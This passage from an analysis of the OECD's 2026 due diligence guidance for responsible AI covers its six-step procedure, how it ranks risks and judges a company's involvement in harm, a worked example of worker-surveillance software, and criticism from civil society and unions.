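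A framework missing from this table may still have provisions on remedy. HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI risks to human rights, is missing from step 6, but the table for step 3 lists its section on "Access to Remedies". Similarly, the due diligence directive's complaints procedure appears under step 4. The AI Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority and, for certain high-risk systems, gives those affected a right to an explanation of a decision. NIST's framework provides for appeals against a system's results.

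These provisions could all help a woman whom the hiring tool rejected, but they stop short of remediation in the RBC sense, which means putting her as far as possible in the position she would have been in without the harm. An explanation may help her prove discrimination, and a complaint to the authority may lead to a correction of the tool, but neither by itself gets her an interview or compensation. ISO/IEC 42001's control on communicating incidents, which the OECD lists under tracking and communication, doesn't require a company to put the harm right either. The tables are therefore fair evidence that other frameworks offer the least help with remediation, but a company would have to read each framework to learn how much it offers.

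The OECD warns that the tables are "not an equivalency framework", because the scope and nature of the expectations may vary. For example, under step 5, on communication, the table cites an article on public reporting for the due diligence directive. For the AI Act, it cites, among others, Article 13, under which the provider of a high-risk system gives information to the organisation that uses it. The X-ray developer could give the hospital excellent instructions without publishing anything about the women its system had failed.

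Two of the EU laws in the tables were also changing when the OECD published the tables in February 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. In December, EU negotiators had agreed to limit the due diligence directive to much larger companies, in general those with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover. These changes affect who has to comply and when, but not what the articles cover, so the tables remain useful for finding provisions. However, the tables don't include dates or size thresholds. For example, a German software company with 2,000 employees would find the directive's article on remediation in the table for step 6, even though the agreed limits exclude the company. The MNE Guidelines' expectations on remedy would still apply to it.

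## How the 2026 due diligence guidance applies both standards to companies

The OECD released the 2026 Guidance on 19 February 2026, at the AI summit in India. Its cross-reference tables refer companies to other frameworks, but most of the text covers what a company should do itself. The procedure comes from the MNE Guidelines, and the AI Principles describe the outcomes a company should aim for. The OECD calls an AI system trustworthy if it embodies the Principles. Under the Guidance, companies assess risks against those outcomes and decide what to prevent or mitigate.

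To follow the procedure, the developer of the X-ray system finds out who the system could hurt and acts on the findings. The Principles suggest what to look for, such as worse rankings for women or rankings that the hospital's doctors cannot understand.

The MNE Guidelines set out outcomes as well as a procedure, because they have their own chapters on human rights, employment and the environment. A system can fall short of an AI principle without hurting anyone. For example, an app is not very transparent if nobody can explain why it recommends a certain film, but its maker could reasonably deal with more harmful problems first.

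### Three groups of companies

The OECD sorts companies by what they do:

- *Suppliers of AI inputs* (Group 1) provide data, labelling, code, finance, cloud computing or chips.
- *Companies in the AI system lifecycle* (Group 2) design, build, test, release or operate systems. They include companies that distribute open-source software or adapt an existing model.
- *Users* (Group 3) apply AI in their own operations, products or services, in any sector.

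A company can belong to several groups. A cloud provider that trains its own models and uses them in customer service belongs to all three.

The AI Principles are addressed to AI actors, most of whom fall into Group 2. The 2026 Guidance also applies to the bank that finances a developer and the hospital that only reads the X-ray rankings, because chapter IX of the MNE Guidelines covers the financing and use of technology. A data supplier may be an AI actor, although the OECD puts data provision in Group 1. All three groups should carry out due diligence, but most of the practical examples are for Group 2, so the supplier will find less advice for its own work.

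Companies that use AI should weigh its potential harms against the other harms they are involved in. A clothing company that finds forced labour in its cotton supply, and also uses a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries, can rightly spend most of its effort on the forced labour.

The 2026 Guidance does not cover mining raw materials or manufacturing hardware components because the OECD has separate guidance on them. A chip manufacturer is in Group 1, but it has to consult another document about the metals in its chips.

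### The six steps in practice

Companies should carry out the six steps at the same time and keep repeating them. The OECD gives many practical examples, which it does not intend as a checklist. One from each step gives an idea of the detail:

1. *Embed responsible conduct.* A company can include its AI policies in staff evaluations, for instance by judging a team partly on energy consumption.
2. *Identify and assess harm.* A company with too many systems to study closely can use a questionnaire for every new one, then examine in depth those that show signs of high risk.
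3. *Stop, prevent or mitigate harm.* Before releasing a system, a developer can write a response plan that lists the events that call for a correction and names who will decide on it.
4. *Track the results.* A developer can test whether its system still works under conditions like those its customers face, and ask affected communities whether it has got better or worse.
5. *Communicate.* A developer can publish information about incidents, including attempts to get round its safeguards.
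6. *Remedy harm.* A company can have an independent panel audit its algorithm to help work out what went wrong and for whom.

For the last step, the OECD also lists five kinds of remedy, which a company may need to combine. If the hiring tool unfairly rejected a woman, restitution might mean a new chance at the job, and compensation could cover her lost earnings. Rehabilitation could include legal or psychological help, and satisfaction could include an apology. Withdrawing the tool would help guarantee that the company did not do the same to other women.

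At every step, the company should engage with the people it may affect. The OECD wants this engagement to be two-way and to happen before major decisions. But it accepts that a company with hundreds of AI systems may have to consult people about its systems in general, and that consultation on a particular product may be practical only in certain high-risk contexts. This is realistic, but it means the company's own view of what is high-risk can determine whether people are consulted about the product that affects them.

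### Ranking the risks

A company that cannot deal with every harm at once should start with the most significant, judged by severity and likelihood. The OECD divides severity into three factors. *Scale* is the gravity of the harm, which is high when AI determines the length of prison sentences. *Scope* is its reach, as when a biased system cancels welfare payments to thousands of families. *Irremediability* is the extent to which the people affected cannot be restored to their earlier situation, for example after a chatbot has recommended self-harm. *Likelihood* is high if, say, 20% of a chatbot's users report that it shares violent content.

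There is no formula for combining a harm's gravity, scope, likelihood and difficulty of remedy. Suppose a chatbot with ten million users shows violent content to two million of them and encourages ten to harm themselves. The violent content has the greater scope and likelihood, but the self-harm is graver and harder to remedy. The OECD expects the developer to monitor both problems and to be able to respond to the one it considers more significant at the time.

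Two conscientious developers could therefore rank the same harms differently. An outsider can still check whether a developer consulted the people at risk, published its reasons and set targets with deadlines, all of which the OECD recommends.

### How involvement determines responsibility

Ranking tells a company where to start. What it should then do depends on how it is involved in the harm.

| Involvement | Meaning | What the company should do |
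|---|---|---|
| Causing | Its own activities produce the harm | Stop or prevent the harm, and remedy any that has occurred |
| Contributing | Its activities produce the harm in combination with those of others, or cause, facilitate or encourage someone else to do so | Stop or prevent its contribution, remedy its part of the harm, and use leverage to reduce the remaining risk |
| Directly linked | A business relationship causes harm connected with the company's operations, products or services | Use leverage to get the business relationship to prevent, mitigate or remedy the harm |

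A contribution to harm counts only if it is substantial. The OECD's example of causing harm is a company that trains a generative model on its subscribers' private data without properly informing them and then fails to stop the model from leaking the data.

A company's involvement in a harm can also change over time. In another of the OECD's examples, a company developing a system to detect skin cancer buys its training images from a firm whose workers label graphic pictures without psychological support. At first, the developer is only directly linked to the harm those workers suffer. If it keeps buying from the firm without addressing the problem, it may eventually be contributing to it.

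### Two sales of the same surveillance system

The distinction between contributing to harm and being directly linked to it matters most to a company that sells a product others can misuse. The OECD gives the example of a company that develops and operates an AI system for monitoring workers' productivity. The system analyses camera footage, emails, internal messages and the programs people use on their laptops. It can flag workers who seem tired or aggressive, or who often make negative statements about their employer.

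The company sells the system to a business that uses it in a distribution warehouse. The customer has reportedly been fined for unlawful union busting and for monitoring workers without their informed consent. It uses the system's analysis of workers' sentiment to help decide whom to dismiss, and fires people it believes are organising a union.

The customer causes this harm, but the OECD concludes that the developer contributes by substantially facilitating it. The system's intended use was likely to lead to harm, and the developer had not built in sufficient safeguards. The developer then supplied the system to a customer whose record made the harm more likely. The developer should therefore stop contributing to the harm, which it may be able to do by suspending the service, and help remedy the harm to the dismissed workers. It should also press the customer to change its conduct.

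In the contrasting case, the developer gives an academic institution access to the same system for a study of worker productivity. The institution also uses it to monitor its own employees without their informed consent. The OECD finds that the developer did not substantially facilitate the harm, because the institution's reported use was unlikely to cause harm and there was no foreseeable reason to treat the institution as a high-risk customer. The developer is presumably still directly linked to the harm through its product, and should use its leverage to get the institution to stop.

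The two cases involve the same product with the same missing safeguards, but they differ in the stated purpose and in what the developer could have foreseen about the customer. A developer cannot escape responsibility by avoiding information about the customer. If a search before the sale would have found the fines, the harm was foreseeable even if nobody searched.

The academic case is still debatable. Any employer, including a university, could be tempted to misuse software that flags criticism of an employer. The commentary on chapter IX expects companies to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a complainant could argue that the developer should at least have limited the system to volunteers in the study. The OECD's conclusion is easier to defend for the period before the developer learns of the misuse. If the developer then keeps the service running and does nothing, it could go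 from being linked to the harm to contributing to it, as in the skin cancer example.

### Suppliers that customers cannot leave

Many companies could not check every supplier and customer, so the OECD suggests concentrating on "control points", the relatively few companies that have business relationships with many others and are, or soon will be, subject to regulation and audits. Chip manufacturers, developers of foundation models (large models that other companies build on) and very large online platforms may qualify. If a thousand companies use the same model, each can check whether the developer carries out due diligence, rather than having to investigate all the developer's suppliers itself.

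This saves work, but the OECD claims only that it provides "some comfort" that someone has dealt with the risks. If all thousand companies rely on the same audit, and it missed how the data labellers were treated, they will all miss it too.

The same concentration makes it harder to act on a bad result. A company can normally threaten to leave a supplier, and the MNE Guidelines allow it to leave as a last resort, when mitigation has failed or isn't feasible or when the harm is severe enough. But the OECD acknowledges that some developers of general-purpose AI and some chip manufacturers are difficult or impossible to leave. A small hospital that depends on one of these developers therefore has little leverage over it.

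A customer in this position should record the problem internally, keep monitoring the supplier and reconsider the relationship if circumstances change. The OECD adds that the customer may benefit from explaining publicly why it is staying. Customers can also build leverage by acting together, within the limits of competition law. These measures are sensible, but none guarantees that the supplier will change.

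Investors may have more influence, especially early in a company's life. The OECD cites a group of investors that approached 44 of the 150 companies in a 2021 benchmark, focusing on those without public AI principles. It credits the group with helping to persuade 14 more companies to announce principles, which brought the total to 47 by 2023. This is evidence that investors can obtain public commitments, but it doesn't show whether the companies changed their products.

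Developers often have more leverage over their customers than their customers have over them. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can restrict a customer's access, updates or support. Developers have much less control over a model that the customer has already downloaded.

### Criticism from civil society and unions

OECD Watch, which represents civil society in the OECD's work on RBC, welcomed the use of the six steps for AI but said the text fell short of expectations. It wanted a list of AI's harms to human rights, workers, the environment, competition and society, with examples. It also objected that the OECD had not singled out governments as users and potential misusers of AI. Another objection was that the OECD had only implied that other standards were weak on remedy and stakeholder engagement.

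The OECD explained in the text that it did not adopt a fixed list of risks because it took a "risk-agnostic approach to remain evergreen", meaning that companies should identify their own main risks and later research could supplement the guidance. This argument is partly persuasive, since a list from 2019 would probably have included little about chatbots that encourage self-harm. But the OECD could have put a list in an annex and updated it separately.

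The 2026 Guidance includes high-risk uses drawn from other frameworks, such as sorting CVs, credit scoring and predictive policing, and its examples deal with workplace surveillance and the mental health of data labellers. However, it does not systematically explain what companies should do about each kind of harm.

That gap is the main complaint in TUAC's *‘Risk-agnostic’ approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*, published the same day as the Guidance. TUAC had supported the project from the start. It argued that unions could have used specific recommendations to show where a company's conduct fell short, and that without them the text was "little more than a collection of broadly available information".

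Some of TUAC's other criticisms are overstated. The surveillance example covers the risks of AI in the workplace, which TUAC said the guidance did not mention. The OECD also recommends a plan that lets stakeholders, including unions, assess and monitor how a company implements its RBC processes, although TUAC said there was no mention of stakeholders actively monitoring risks. TUAC has a stronger case on collective bargaining. The OECD leaves collective bargaining out of its advice on the six steps, even though a collective agreement could bind an employer to limits on surveillance.

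The OECD advises companies dealing with governments to state their commitment to human rights where local law conflicts with international standards, to negotiate this before deployment if they can, and to avoid helping to repress peaceful protest. It says they should "consider" staying out of, or leaving, places where they cannot respect human rights. Linis-Dinco argues in *Manushya’s Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, written for a foundation that works across Southeast Asia, that "consider" is far too weak for companies whose technology helps states imprison dissidents.

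The involvement test is stricter than this wording suggests. If a company sells a surveillance system without adequate safeguards to a police force known for arresting peaceful protesters, it would probably count as contributing to the harm under the reasoning in the warehouse case. It should then stop contributing and help remedy the harm. OECD Watch is right that an example involving a government would have made this clear.

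Linis-Dinco also objects to calling human rights violations "risks", because the word turns them into probabilities that a company can manage or even accept. The RBC definition of risk partly answers this objection, since it covers only harm to others. It does not address the statement's complaint that excluding the mining of cobalt for chips from due diligence on AI is absurd. Separate OECD guidance covers minerals, but a reader who consults only the AI guidance will not learn how to address harm to miners.

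Business at OECD does not seem to have published a position on the final text. Its report on a June 2026 session, *Business shares ten lessons learned from fifty years of responsible business conduct*, makes its general views clear. The organisation wants RBC policy to be risk-based, proportionate and practical, asks the OECD for more guidance that companies can use, and warns that fragmented regulation diverts resources from meaningful action. The 2026 Guidance fits these preferences fairly well.

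A union paper, TUAC's *The way forward for the OECD Guidelines for MNEs on RBC* (2026), also from June, calls for binding due diligence laws and for sanctions on companies that refuse to take part in NCP cases. It cites an OECD review of responsible business as confirming a stark gap between commitments to the MNE Guidelines and their implementation. That finding is about RBC in general, but it is a reason to doubt that companies will follow voluntary guidance on AI just because it exists.

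### The online tool and early use

The OECD would have a stronger case for leaving a fixed list out of the guidance if it kept an up-to-date one elsewhere. In *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, published the same day as the guidance, Abelson and Bijelic (2026) promised an online navigation tool later that year, with updates on new frameworks and use cases. OECD Watch planned to press for use cases on the leading risks and types of company. Australia's NCP announced that the OECD would launch the tool between 29 June and 3 July 2026, the week of the 50th anniversary of the MNE Guidelines.

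The promised AI navigator for companies probably did not appear at the anniversary forum. The OECD (2026) programme for the forum listed the launch of an RBC Policy Navigator, which gives examples of government policies, but no AI tool for companies. *Responsible business for a world in transition* (OECD, 2026), written after the event, does not mention one either. In early December, the site menu on the OECD.AI page *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* listed a policy toolkit for governments, an incident monitor and a catalogue of tools, but not the promised navigator. The OECD may have released some of the material less visibly, for example inside the catalogue.

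There is also no clear public sign that a company, an NCP case or a law has used the 2026 Guidance. Professional bodies have publicised it; India's institute of company secretaries, for example, summarised it for members in March. Petterson, in *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, urged all enterprises to apply it despite the criticism. The law firm Ropes & Gray thought it could help companies comply with mandatory human rights due diligence laws, but noted that its concepts would be new to many people in AI and technology departments. The OECD warns companies not to rely on the Guidance as a blueprint for legal compliance.

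The lack of NCP cases is only weak evidence that the 2026 Guidance has failed, because it was published so recently. An NCP should take about a year to complete a case, so even a complaint filed in February 2026 might still be open. Complainants also don't have to wait for AI guidance before they file, and the complaint about the Swiss bank and the Chinese surveillance company is older than the 2026 Guidance.
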